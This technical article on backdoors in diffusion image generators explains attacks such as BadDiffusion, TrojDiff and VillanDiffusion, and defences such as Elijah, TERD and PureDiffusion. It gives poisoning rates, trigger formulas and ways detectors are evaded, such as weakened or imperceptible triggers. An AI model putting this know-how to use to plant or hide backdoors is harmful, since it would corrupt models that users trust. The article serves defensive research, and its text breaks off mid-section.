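# Using Backdoors to Defend Generative Models Against Backdoors

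## What is a backdoor in a diffusion model?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a visual pattern, a word or a phrase. The model otherwise works normally, but the trigger makes it produce an output that an attacker chose beforehand, called the target. Researchers first studied backdoors mainly in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Since the end of 2022 they have also built them into diffusion models, the generative models behind many image generators, and looked for defences. Some defences use the attacker's own technique, with the defender planting a second backdoor, or training the model on a trigger, to find, block or erase the original one.

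Training a large image generator is expensive, so developers often download a finished model from a public site such as Hugging Face and adapt it. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes an attacker who publishes a doctored model and a user who checks the quality of its pictures, finds them as good as advertised and adopts it. The attacker needs ordinary images to stay good, so that people will use the model, and needs the trigger to reliably produce the target.

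### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to undo damage. During training, a program takes a real image x_0 and adds random noise to it in many small steps, often a thousand, until practically nothing of the image remains. A single step is

x_t = sqrt(α_t) x_{t−1} + sqrt(1−α_t) ε

where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution and α_t, a number slightly below 1, sets how much of the previous image survives. The program does not have to run these steps one after another, because adding Gaussian noise many times has the same effect as adding a larger dose once. It can jump from the original image to any step:

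x_t = sqrt(ᾱ_t) x_0 + sqrt(1−ᾱ_t) ε

Here ᾱ_t is the product of the α values up to step t. Early on, ᾱ_t is close to 1 and x_t looks like the image. By the last step, T, ᾱ_t is close to 0 and x_t is almost pure noise. When ᾱ_t equals 0.25, the image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise has a weight of about 0.87.

The neural network, usually a U-Net, takes x_t and the step number t and predicts ε, the noise added to the image. Training minimises the squared difference between ε and the prediction, written ε_θ(x_t, t). Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image, because the formula above can be solved for x_0 given x_t and ε.

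To generate a new image, a procedure called a sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step:

x_{t−1} = (1/sqrt(α_t)) · (x_t − ((1−α_t)/sqrt(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z

The last term adds back a small amount of fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t. This is the sampler of the original denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). Later samplers, such as DDIM, need far fewer steps, and some add no fresh noise, a difference that matters to attackers.

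### Why altered training images are not enough

To put a backdoor in a classifier, an attacker can stamp a small patch on some of the training images and change their labels to a class he chooses. A model trained on this data in the ordinary way learns to assign that class to images with the patch, so the attacker doesn't need to change the training code.

This recipe fails on a basic diffusion model, which has no labels and generates images from noise that the sampler draws. Editing the training images changes x_0, but the training program still mixes the images with zero-mean noise, so the network never trains on noise that contains a trigger. The attacker usually has to alter the noising process as well. Ordinary training examples still run from a real image to plain noise, while poisoned examples run from the target image to noise centred on the trigger. The network learns to reverse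 both processes, and the starting noise determines which one it reverses.

In their follow-up paper, *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) write that "traditional data poisoning does not work with diffusion models". This is true for triggers in the noise but not in general, because an attacker who hides the trigger in a text prompt can succeed by altering only captions and images.

An attacker also has more kinds of target to choose from in a diffusion model than in a classifier, where the attacker can only pick a wrong label. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, sorts the targets into five types: a fixed image, a patch pasted onto an otherwise normal image, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. The attacks that put their trigger in the noise mostly aim to produce a fixed image.

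### Three attacks in one formula

Three attacks of this kind recur throughout the literature on defences: BadDiffusion, which is the method of the 2022 paper, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, write them in a common form. With δ for the attacker's trigger, one step of the poisoned noising process is

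x_t = a(t) x_{t−1} + b(t) δ + c(t) ε

The first term carries over content from the previous step and the last adds noise, as in a clean model. The middle term is the trigger shift, the small dose of trigger that enters at each step. In a clean model b(t) is zero. Each attack chooses its coefficients so that the direct jump to step t still exists, and the attacks are easiest to compare in that form. With y for the target image,

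x_t = A(t) y + B(t) δ + C(t) ε

| Process | Content, A(t) | Trigger, B(t) | Noise, C(t) | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean DDPM (a real image in place of y) | sqrt(ᾱ_t) | 0 | sqrt(1−ᾱ_t) | plain noise |
| BadDiffusion | sqrt(ᾱ_t) | 1 − sqrt(ᾱ_t) | sqrt(1−ᾱ_t) | full-strength noise centred on δ |
| TrojDiff | sqrt(ᾱ_t) | (1−γ) sqrt(1−ᾱ_t) | γ sqrt(1−ᾱ_t) | weaker noise centred on (1−γ)δ |
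| VillanDiffusion | α̂(t) | ρ̂(t) | β̂(t) | noise centred on δ, at the model's own final strength |

BadDiffusion leaves the content and noise terms unchanged and adds the trigger with the weight that the content loses. Where ᾱ_t is 0.25, the mixture holds 0.5 of the target, 0.5 of the trigger and 0.87 of noise. In the original paper, the trigger term is a clean training image with the trigger stamped on it, which later papers simplify to the trigger alone. BadDiffusion also trains the network to predict, on poisoned examples, the noise plus the trigger multiplied by sqrt(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+sqrt(α_t)). The standard sampler then subtracts the trigger bit by bit, as though it were noise, so at generation time the attacker only has to add the trigger to the starting noise.

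*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) introduced a blending coefficient γ, between 0 and 1, to mix the trigger with the noise. Diffusion models use values scaled roughly from −1 to 1, and adding the trigger at full strength would push the input out of that range. With γ at 0.6, the value in most of the experiments, the final input is 40% trigger and 60% noise. The trigger can be a whole picture blended into the noise, such as Hello Kitty, or a white square in one corner. For the square, γ is 1 outside the patch and 0.1 inside it.

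When Chen and colleagues removed the remaining tenth of noise from the patch by setting γ to 0 there, the share of generated images that fell within the target distribution dropped from 75.3% to 40.1% in one test on a DDPM, and a grey patch kept appearing in the corner. They attribute this to the model being unable to turn completely fixed pixels into varied outputs.

TrojDiff also widened the choice of target. The target can be one fixed image, any image from a class in the training data, or any image from a class the data never contained, such as handwritten eights from a model trained on photographs. However, the attacker must control generation, because the network learns to predict only the noise and the attacker's own sampler removes the trigger. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on defence, lists the trigger's coefficient in the training loss as zero for TrojDiff and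 non-zero for the other two main attacks. A defence that assumes the network was trained to output part of the trigger therefore makes an assumption that does not hold for TrojDiff.

VillanDiffusion generalises BadDiffusion. It accepts any schedule for content, α̂(t), and for noise, β̂(t), instead of the fixed DDPM coefficients, and computes the step-by-step values numerically. It therefore also covers score-based models, an older type of diffusion model in which the image keeps its full weight while the noise increases. Chou and colleagues call the trigger's weight, ρ̂(t), the correction term.

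The second repair matches the trigger correction to the sampler. BadDiffusion derived its correction for a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, but according to Chou and colleagues in 2023, a sampler that adds none needs a correction twice as large. In the appendix of the 2022 paper, a model with 10% of its training examples poisoned had an average error of 0.0095 against the target image under the original sampler, and 0.128 under DDIM, which adds no noise. A clean model, which was never trained to produce the target, scores 0.148, so the backdoor had nearly stopped working under DDIM. VillanDiffusion trains with the correction that suits the sampler, and poisoning about 10% of the same data was then enough for the backdoor to work across seven samplers.

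### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target. Papers use different tests for whether an output matches the target. Chen and colleagues use a separate classifier to check whether a generated image belongs to the target class. VillanDiffusion counts a success when the mean squared error (MSE) between the output and the target image falls below a threshold. Lin and colleagues use either a vision model or the language model GPT-4o to check for the target.

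An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the classifier is. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, TrojDiff's blended trigger made a DDPM produce horses with an ASR of 90.1%. The same classifier recognised only 90.0% of real horse photographs, so many of the apparent failures may be classifier errors. The white-square trigger had a lower ASR of 79.3%. Comparing ASRs from different papers is risky unless they used the same classifier.

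The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In the attacks discussed here, these are the examples that go through the altered noising process. A low rate makes the attack harder, and according to Truong and Le it also makes defense harder, because a faint backdoor is harder to find.

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, measures the quality of ordinary images. A pretrained image-recognition network extracts features from a large set of generated images and from a set of real ones, and the FID is the distance between the two sets of features. A lower FID means better images. The user in the 2022 scenario checks the FID before adopting a model, and a model with a good backdoor still passes this check.

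### What BadDiffusion achieved in 2022

Chou and colleagues took a DDPM that Google had trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. They used five target images and two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, each 14 pixels wide. They concluded that a poisoning rate of 5% was enough in most settings.

Their own tables support a more cautious reading. One of their measures, structural similarity, is 1 when the output is identical to the target and close to 0 when the two are unrelated:

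| Poisoning rate | Structural similarity to the target, across ten trigger–target pairs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 to 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.99 to 1.00 |

With 5% poisoning, the fine-tuned models clearly had the backdoor, but it was unreliable. With 10%, it was reliable. For models trained from scratch for 400 epochs, 5% was enough, and with the grey box they produced both tested targets almost perfectly. However, these models made worse ordinary images, with an FID of about 18, compared with 8.5 to 10 for the fine-tuned models.

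The FID check would not have caught the fine-tuned models. At 5% poisoning, they scored between 8.1 and 9.9, better than the 14.8 of the clean model that Chou and colleagues started from. The extra training probably explains the gain, since they call these scores competitive with those of models fine-tuned on clean data. Quality did suffer at extreme poisoning rates, but only with one of the triggers. With 90% of the examples poisoned, the FID rose as high as 55 with the grey box but stayed below 8 with the stop sign.

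On CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses and the target was a picture of a cat. Poisoning 20% of the examples cut the error between the triggered output and the cat picture from 0.385 to 0.003, and the FID improved slightly. A second pair, with the grey box as trigger and a hat as target, needed 30%. The models are small by today's standards, and the results matter mainly because later defences used the same grey boxes and stop signs, and often the same data.

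### Inversion, detection and removal

The same paper contains an early defence, which Chou and colleagues say they found by accident. At every denoising step, the sampler clips its estimate of the final image to the valid pixel range. In one setting with 20% poisoning, this raised the error against the target from 0.00001 to 0.109 and left the FID unchanged. They warned that stronger attacks might get past clipping, and this happened when they applied it to VillanDiffusion in 2023. Most samplers of the newer type still produced the target, and their ordinary images got worse.

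Even where clipping works, the user does not learn whether the model has a backdoor or what the trigger is, and any backdoor stays in the weights. Defences designed to do more involve up to three separate tasks.

Trigger inversion means recovering a working trigger from a suspect model without knowing the attacker's trigger. For a classifier, the defender can take each class in turn and search for a small pattern that pushes every input into that class. A diffusion model's target could be any image, so the defender has no such list to work through. The recovered trigger τ may differ from the attacker's trigger δ and still work. Truong and Le report cases in which τ produced the target more often than δ did.

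Detection means deciding whether a model, or a single input, carries a backdoor. Inversion returns some pattern even when the model is clean, so the defender still has to judge whether that pattern indicates a backdoor. Truong and Le acknowledge this limitation in their own inversion method and add a separate test for detection.

Removing a backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger no longer works while normal outputs stay good. Further training on clean images does not reliably do this.

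A method can do well at one task and not attempt another. TERD inverts triggers and detects both poisoned inputs and poisoned models. Elijah, an earlier defence by An and colleagues, also removes the backdoor. PureDiffusion, by Truong and Le, covers inversion and detection but not removal, so a user who finds a backdoor with it still has a backdoored model. The phrase "Using Backdoor to Counter Backdoor" in the paper's original title suggests that the method also removes backdoors.

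A defender can put a backdoor to use in four ways:

- Plant one in a copy of the suspect model, with a surrogate trigger s of the defender's own choice, and measure how strongly s shows up in the network's output at each step. PureDiffusion uses such measurements in its search for δ.
- Recover a trigger τ, then retrain the model so that inputs containing τ lead to ordinary outputs.
- Train in a defensive backdoor, whose harmless response overrides the attacker's whenever the defender adds its trigger to the input.
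- Let a model learn the poisoned data on purpose, and use what it has learned to pick out the examples that the attacker altered.

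## How can a defender recover an unknown trigger?

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for triggers in classifiers one label at a time. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that would push almost any image into that label. It adjusts a colour pattern and a mask, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern covers, until more than 99% of clean images receive the chosen label, while penalising large masks. If an attacker has taught a model that a white square means label 4, a small square is enough to move any image to label 4, while the other labels need far larger changes. An abnormally small patch is therefore a sign of a backdoor. All six backdoored models tested had such a patch, and none of the matching clean models did.

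The time needed to recover a trigger grows with the number of labels. For a model that recognises 1,283 faces, the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang and colleagues cut the total to 1.3 hours by abandoning unpromising labels early.

A defender can't repeat this search for every possible target image, because even at CIFAR-10's size, with 3,072 colour values at 256 levels each, there are about 10^7398 possible images. The classifier method also needs clean images to stamp the patch on, whereas this kind of diffusion model starts from noise. Without a list of labels, the defender also has no set of patches to compare by size. Defences for diffusion models instead look for the trace that a trigger leaves in the network's output.

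### Elijah's search for the trigger

An, Chou and colleagues (2023) describe *Elijah* as the first framework for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. The team includes all three inventors of BadDiffusion. Their defender has the model's weights but knows nothing about the attack, and needs no training images to search for the trigger.

Their starting point is that a trigger has to keep working through the whole denoising process. If triggered and ordinary inputs became indistinguishable halfway through, the model could no longer steer the triggered ones to the target. An and colleagues therefore expect a gap between the two at every step, and they model this gap as a multiple of the trigger. With M for the network and τ for the candidate trigger, the condition at the first denoising step, T, is

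E[M(ε + τ, T)] − E[M(ε, T)] = λτ

where E is the average over many random draws of the noise ε. Adding τ to the input must shift the average output by λ times τ. The second average is about zero, because the network predicts noise and the noise has a mean of zero. The defender then looks for the τ that minimises

||E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ||

Suppose the attacker's trigger has the value 0.8 at some pixel and the network learned to output half of it. With the correct τ, the average output at that pixel is 0.4, which equals 0.5 × 0.8, so the pixel adds nothing to the loss.

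The condition should hold at every step, but An and colleagues use only the first, where the defender knows that a triggered input is plain noise plus the full trigger. At later steps, the defender would have to run the sampler to find out what a triggered input looks like, which takes longer.

The search starts with random values between 0 and 1 for τ. For small images, each round adds the current τ to a batch of 100 noise samples, runs the network once, averages the outputs and adjusts τ to reduce the loss. The search runs 100 rounds for a DDPM.

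The defender still has to choose λ. An and colleagues tuned it on known attacks, trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on a subset of models and keeping 0.5 because it gave the best detection results.

The loss also does not rule out an empty trigger. When τ is zero everywhere, the average output and λτ are both about zero, so the condition is satisfied. The result therefore depends partly on where the search starts and when it stops.

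### How Elijah tells a backdoored model from a clean one

To judge the recovered pattern, An and colleagues add τ to fresh noise, generate 16 images and compute two scores.

The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images. If τ activates a backdoor, the images should all be copies of the target, so the score should be low (despite the name, a lower score means more uniform images). The total-variation score measures noise in the images by how much neighbouring pixels differ. A backdoored model should score low here too, because the target is normally a clear picture. A clean model tends to turn noise shifted by τ into poor images, because it has never trained on such noise.

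An and colleagues tested two ways of using the scores. In the first, the defender has clean models and models with a different kind of backdoor from the one they are looking for, and trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to separate them. For example, the defender can train on models attacked with BadDiffusion to look for TrojDiff. In the second, the defender has only clean models and sets a threshold that 5% of them would score below. The defender then treats any model that scores below the threshold as backdoored.

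The test covered 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, with three attacks and 13 samplers. The detection accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Attack and model | Random forest | Uniformity threshold | Total-variation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 92.0 | 98.2 |
| BadDiffusion, DDPM, CelebA-HQ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TrojDiff, DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 100 | 96.4 |
| TrojDiff, DDIM sampler, CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 100 | 96.4 |
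| VillanDiffusion, score-based model, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion model, CelebA-HQ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VillanDiffusion, average of 11 fast samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 |

A latent diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image. The 98.4% for TrojDiff is consistent with one mistake among 61 models. In smaller tests, Elijah also found every backdoor for TrojDiff triggers 3 to 9 pixels wide and for BadDiffusion poisoning rates from 5% to 90%.

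The recovered trigger usually differed from the attacker's, which An and colleagues do not regard as a problem for either detection or removal.

They also tried two adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of Elijah. One trained the network to suppress the shift at step T, where Elijah checks for it. The other trained step T on clean data only and introduced the shift from the next step onwards. Both backdoors failed, because the sampler must carry the trigger through its first step to reach the part of the process that the attacker altered. This is good evidence that an attacker of this kind can't simply hide the shift. But neither attack tried to evade the uniformity score, which an attacker might defeat by choosing a varied target.

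### How TERD avoids guessing λ

Mo and colleagues designed TERD so that the defender doesn't need to know λ. On poisoned examples, the attacker trains the network to output the noise plus some multiple of the trigger, λ_t δ. The multiple depends on the attack and the step, and the defender knows neither λ_t nor δ. But the term is the same whatever noise the program draws. For two independent draws, ε₁ and ε₂, with the same trigger,

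[M(x_t(ε₁), t) − ε₁] − [M(x_t(ε₂), t) − ε₂] = λ_t δ − λ_t δ = 0

In the example with a trigger value of 0.8 and a λ of 0.5, noise values of 0.3 and −1.1 give outputs of 0.7 and −0.7. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.4 in both cases, so the difference is zero. If λ is 0, as in TrojDiff, subtracting the noise leaves 0 in both cases, so the difference is still zero. Elijah's formula with λ fixed at 0.5 would instead compare an average output of 0 with 0.4 and penalise the correct trigger.

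Mo and colleagues show that this difference can never exceed the attacker's own training loss (up to a constant factor). If the true trigger brings the training loss to zero, it also brings the difference to zero. The reverse doesn't follow, and an empty trigger again scores well, since the network predicts ordinary noise accurately. They therefore subtract a small reward for the size of the trigger:

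||[M(x_t(ε₁, τ), t) − ε₁] − [M(x_t(ε₂, τ), t) − ε₂]|| − w||τ||

The weight w is 0.00005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0005 on larger images. The search can get the reward on a backdoored model by converging on a real trigger, but Mo and colleagues argue that it ends close to zero on a clean model.

The defender needs x_t, the noisy image at step t, to compute the loss, but x_t depends on the attacker's target. The search gets around this in two stages.

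The first stage uses only the noisiest 1% of steps, where almost nothing of the target remains and the trigger is at nearly full strength, so the defender can replace the target with random noise. Mo and colleagues prove that the distributions produced by the real target and by its replacement never move further apart as the process adds noise, so the error from the replacement is smallest at these steps. This stage runs for 3,000 rounds and gives a rough estimate of τ.

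The second stage feeds τ to a fast ten-step sampler and uses the resulting image as an estimate of the target. With this estimate, the search can use both the noisiest steps and the cleanest 1%, where x_t nearly equals the target. Because the sampler is differentiable, the program can compute how a small change in τ would alter the image, and it refines τ for another 1,000 rounds.

Across the three attacks, TERD classified every model correctly when it used both stages. With the first stage alone, it recognised an average of only a third of clean models as clean. With the second alone, it recognised all the clean models but missed an average of about a fifth of the backdoored ones.

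The whole search took between 11 and 24 minutes on one A100 graphics card, less than 1% of the time needed to train each model.

### Detection without looking at the images

Elijah checks a model for a backdoor using the images it generates. TERD uses the trigger itself and can check either a single input or a whole model.

To check an input, the defender compares two normal distributions. Clean noise is centred on zero, and triggered noise is centred on τ. TERD rejects an input that is more likely under the triggered distribution. When both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, this amounts to rejecting any input x for which

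x · τ > ||τ||² / 2

If τ equals the true trigger, the probability of wrongly rejecting clean noise is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds ||τ||/2. A square trigger 14 pixels wide covers 588 colour values. If each is 0.5, ||τ|| is about 12 and the error rate is below one in a billion. Perfect scores on this task are therefore less surprising than they look if the search has found roughly the right trigger.

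TERD checks a model by measuring how far the recovered distribution is from clean noise, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When the two distributions have equal standard deviations, each colour value contributes τ_i²/2 to the divergence. TERD takes the mean and variance of these contributions. A trigger spread over the whole image raises the mean, while a small patch raises the variance because most of the trigger's values are zero. A clean model should score low on both. The defender can train a one-layer network on the two numbers, or use only clean models and flag anything more than three standard deviations above their average.

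Mo and colleagues tested 100 clean models and 120 backdoored ones for each attack on CIFAR-10, along with 50,000 clean inputs and 50,000 backdoored ones. TERD classified every model and input correctly, with either type of model detector. The detectors set up on CIFAR-10 also made no errors on the larger face images of CelebA and CelebA-HQ, on score-based models, or on consistency models, a newer type that can generate an image in very few steps. TERD was just as accurate with triggers from 4 to 14 pixels wide and with poisoning rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Mo and colleagues did not test lower rates because the attacks failed below 2%.

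The 120 models cover only six settings, with 20 models each, and every attack used only two triggers. The results show that TERD works reliably on these triggers, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work on unfamiliar ones.

The recovered triggers were also inexact. For BadDiffusion, the distance between τ and δ was 20.7, compared with 32.9 for Elijah. A distance of 20.7 spread evenly over 3,072 values is an error of about 0.37 per value, on a scale that runs roughly from −1 to 1. For TrojDiff, the distance was 4.3, compared with 22.6 for Elijah.

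Mo and colleagues' adaptive attack weakens the trigger by multiplying it by a number η between 0 and 1, which moves triggered noise closer to clean noise. Detection suffered only when η was very low, such as 0.1 for TrojDiff. This fits the formula for checking inputs, in which shrinking the example's trigger to a tenth raises the error rate to about 27%, even if the defender recovers it perfectly. They report that the model's ordinary images also became much worse at this point, so a user would notice. The test varied only the trigger's strength. An attacker who optimised its shape against TERD's loss could be harder to catch, and *UIBDiffusion* (2024) reports an imperceptible trigger that gets past both TERD and Elijah.

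### Why Elijah did badly in TERD's tests

Mo and colleagues ran Elijah on their own models and got results very different from the near-perfect ones in the original paper:

| Attack | Trained detector: clean models recognised / backdoored models caught | Clean-only threshold: clean models recognised / backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% / 51.7% | 68% / 21.6% |
| TrojDiff | 0% / 100% | 60% / 47.5% |
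| VillanDiffusion | 3% / 62.3% | 50% / 58.3% |

Their paper counts a recognised clean model as a "true positive", the reverse of the usual convention. On TrojDiff, the trained detector labelled every model as backdoored.

They give three reasons for Elijah's failures. The first is its fixed λ of 0.5, which they describe as a compromise between a true value of 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. The objection is sound for TrojDiff, but the value of 1 looks like a mistake, because their own formula, sqrt(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+sqrt(α_t)), gives about 0.5 at the last noising step. If so, 0.5 is nearly correct for BadDiffusion, and the fixed λ can't explain why Elijah missed half of those models.

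They also object to the assumption that triggered images all look alike. When TrojDiff targets a whole class, its outputs vary as much as ordinary pictures do, so the uniformity score detects little. An and colleagues measured attack success by closeness to one target image, so they probably tested TrojDiff only in its single-image form. Mo and colleagues tested all three types of target.

Finally, they dispute An and colleagues' view that the difference between the recovered trigger τ and the attacker's trigger δ is harmless. An imperfect τ may shift the first step correctly but still fail to produce the target after many steps. The generated images then deteriorate, and a detector that relies on them fails, even if τ is close enough to δ to reveal the backdoor directly. This could explain the BadDiffusion result, which neither λ nor the target seems to have caused.

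Some of the gap may come from the test itself. Mo and colleagues trained their detector on five clean models and 50 backdoored ones that all used BadDiffusion's grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target. If they trained Elijah's detector on the same 55 models, its training data was much less varied than the data An and colleagues used. Mo and colleagues' VillanDiffusion models were also EDMs, a type absent from the original test. In the clean-only results, a threshold set to fail 5% of clean models passed only 50% to 68% of them, which suggests that the clean models used to set the threshold differed from those in the test. TERD handled the same conditions without error, so it does seem to transfer better, but the exact percentages for Elijah are harder to trust.

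### What the attacker must do for these methods to work

Both methods work only if the attacker adds one fixed pattern to the starting noise. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a trigger generator that varies the pattern between inputs, and a search for a single τ is poorly suited to finding such triggers. Neither method searches for triggers in text prompts. Mo and colleagues exclude these because, they argue, it is easy to defend against them by cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the prompts.

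Elijah also needs the network's output to contain about half the trigger at the first denoising step, and the target to be a single clear image. TERD needs neither, but it requires the noise and image content to follow the model's normal schedule, and the trigger to be strong enough to separate the two noise distributions. TERD also depends partly on the attack. Mo and colleagues fit TrojDiff's noise strength, γ, along with the trigger, but set it to 1 for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to decide whether to fit γ.

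*Diff-Cleanse* (2024) recovers a trigger by running the sampler on noise plus a candidate pattern and adjusting the pattern based on the finished images, so it needs no value for λ. The defender needs the model's weights to do this. For users who can only submit inputs and look at the results, *UFID* (2024) slightly perturbs a suspicious input and checks whether the generated images stay unusually similar.

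*PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) keeps Elijah's idea of matching the network's output to a multiple of the trigger, but it searches over many denoising steps and uses a separately measured multiplier, λ_t, for each. Truong and Le attribute Elijah's weaker results to its use of only the first step.

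## How does planting a second backdoor help find the first?

An and colleagues searched for a trigger using only the first denoising step. To use later steps as well, a defender needs a separate multiplier, λ_t, for each step. With PureDiffusion, which Truong and Le published in September 2024 and extended in February 2025, the defender plants a second backdoor and measures the multipliers on it. If the same multipliers apply to the attacker's trigger, the defender can use them to search for that trigger over many steps.

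### Measuring λ_t with a trigger the defender knows

The defender picks a surrogate trigger s and a target image, and trains a copy of the suspect model to produce that target whenever the starting noise contains s. If the suspect model already has a backdoor, the copy now has two. The defender then runs the copy from noise plus s and records the network's output, ε_θ, at every denoising step.

Each output should contain some multiple of s. To estimate it, *PureDiffusion* takes the λ_t that minimises the squared distance between the output and λ_t s. Setting the derivative to zero gives

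λ_t = (ε_θ · s) / ||s||²

The dot product multiplies the two patterns value by value and adds the results. Suppose s is 0.8 at 100 points and zero everywhere else, and the output averages 0.4 at those points. The dot product is 100 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 and ||s||² is 100 × 0.8² = 64, so λ_t is 32/64 = 0.5.

The output also contains the network's prediction of the noise. In this example, the trigger's share of the output has a length of 4, while the noise, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, has a length of about 55. Most of the noise cancels in the dot product because it points in a random direction, but a single run would still typically miss the true λ_t by about 0.12. Averaging 100 runs would cut the error to about 0.01. Truong and Le omit the noise from their formulas as negligible, which is reasonable only after such averaging.

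"Using Backdoors to Defend Generative Models Against Backdoors" reports nearly the same curve for the multiplier λ_t with each of several trigger–target pairs. This supports the method's key assumption, that the multiplier doesn't depend on the trigger's shape or size. It also means the measurement can't reveal whether the suspect model has a backdoor, since a copy of a clean model should give the same curve.

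Once the defender has the multipliers, he discards the copy, along with the second backdoor. The search for δ should run on the original model, because in the copy s would satisfy the search condition just as well as δ does, and the defender might recover his own trigger.

### Searching over many steps

The defender starts with a random pattern τ and adjusts it to minimise

E ||ε_θ(x_t(τ, ε), t) − λ_t τ||²

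where x_t(τ, ε) is the noisy image that the model reaches at step t after starting from noise plus τ. In each round, the program picks a step at random, runs the sampler from the first step down to that one and computes the loss there. It then works out how a small change in τ would have affected the loss through every pass of the network along the way, and updates τ. A pattern that satisfies Elijah's condition at the first step may fail it ten steps later, so checking more steps should rule out more false answers.

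PureDiffusion's formula also treats the noise differently from Elijah's. Elijah averages the outputs first and then measures their distance from λτ, so the noise mostly cancels. PureDiffusion measures the distance for each noise draw and then averages, which leaves the noise in the loss. Its loss equals the square of Elijah's plus the variance of the outputs, so the search also favours patterns that make the outputs vary less. Neither PureDiffusion paper examines whether this affects the result.

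Tracing a change back through many network passes takes a lot of memory, so in 2024 Truong and Le used only the first 10 of 1,000 steps, with 40 noise samples per round. They ran most searches for 30 rounds but allowed more for difficult triggers. A real defender wouldn't know which triggers were difficult, and so might not match some of these results.

In the 2025 version, Truong and Le search the first 50 steps, with 8 samples per round, and add a second stage that refines τ. This stage uses what they call the denoising-consistency loss:

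||[ε_θ(x_t(τ, ε₁), t) − n(ε₁)] − [ε_θ(x_t(τ, ε₂), t) − n(ε₂)]||²

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are two independent noise draws, and n(ε) is the part of the output that accounts for the noise. If τ activates the backdoor, both runs lead to the same target, so their outputs should match once the program subtracts the noise part from each. The loss does not require λ_t. The refinement runs for 500 rounds with 16 samples each.

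This loss is nearly the same as TERD's, although Truong and Le present it as new. The main differences are that PureDiffusion obtains x_t by running the sampler and has no reward for larger triggers. To avoid an empty trigger, it relies on starting from the pattern found in the first stage.

### Calculating λ_t without a second backdoor

For BadDiffusion, the defender can calculate λ_t instead of measuring it. One step of the poisoned noising process is

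x_t = sqrt(α_t) x_{t−1} + (1 − sqrt(α_t)) δ + sqrt(1−α_t) ε

To reverse this step, the model has to arrive, on average, at

(1/sqrt(α_t)) · (x_t − (1 − sqrt(α_t)) δ − ((1−α_t)/sqrt(1−ᾱ_t)) ε)

The attacker leaves the standard sampler unchanged, and it arrives at

(1/sqrt(α_t)) · (x_t − ((1−α_t)/sqrt(1−ᾱ_t)) ε_θ)

The two expressions are equal when the network outputs

ε_θ = ε + [(1 − sqrt(α_t)) sqrt(1−ᾱ_t) / (1−α_t)] δ

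The fraction in square brackets is λ_t. Because 1−α_t equals (1 − sqrt(α_t))(1 + sqrt(α_t)), it simplifies to

λ_t = sqrt(1−ᾱ_t) / (1 + sqrt(α_t))

Neither the trigger nor the target appears in the formula, which explains why Truong and Le measured the same curve for every pair. (Their 2024 paper misprints the noising step, with ᾱ_t where α_t belongs. Taken literally, this would make λ_t about 50 at the first denoising step. The derivation that follows uses the correct expression, and the 2025 paper corrects the misprint.)

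The 2024 paper claims to offer the first way to estimate these multipliers at every step, but its formula is the same one Chou and colleagues published in 2022 as part of BadDiffusion's training loss. The surrogate measurements mainly confirm that the network learns what the attack trains it to do.

With 1,000 steps and a noise level β_t = 1 − α_t that rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, the settings of the 2024 experiments, the formula gives:

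| Step t | α_t | ᾱ_t | λ_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (first denoising step) | 0.980 | 0.00004 | 0.50 |
| 950 | 0.981 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.990 | 0.079 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.897 | 0.16 |

Elijah's 0.5 is therefore almost exactly right for BadDiffusion. Truong and Le criticised the value in 2024 as chosen without justification, but in 2025 they wrote that their measurements explain why it works.

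The table also casts doubt on how much the second backdoor contributes. λ_t falls a long way over the whole process, but PureDiffusion searches only the early steps, and λ_t falls only from 0.5025 to 0.5024 between steps 1,000 and 950. A fixed value of 0.5 would have worked practically as well there. PureDiffusion's advantage over Elijah against BadDiffusion is therefore unlikely to come from better multipliers. It more likely comes from checking several steps. Truong and Le could have tested this by running the same search with λ fixed at 0.5, but neither paper reports such a test.

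### When the attack is not BadDiffusion

Other attacks have other multipliers. For TrojDiff, Truong and Le derive

λ_t = k_t (1−γ) sqrt(1−ᾱ_t) / (1−α_t)

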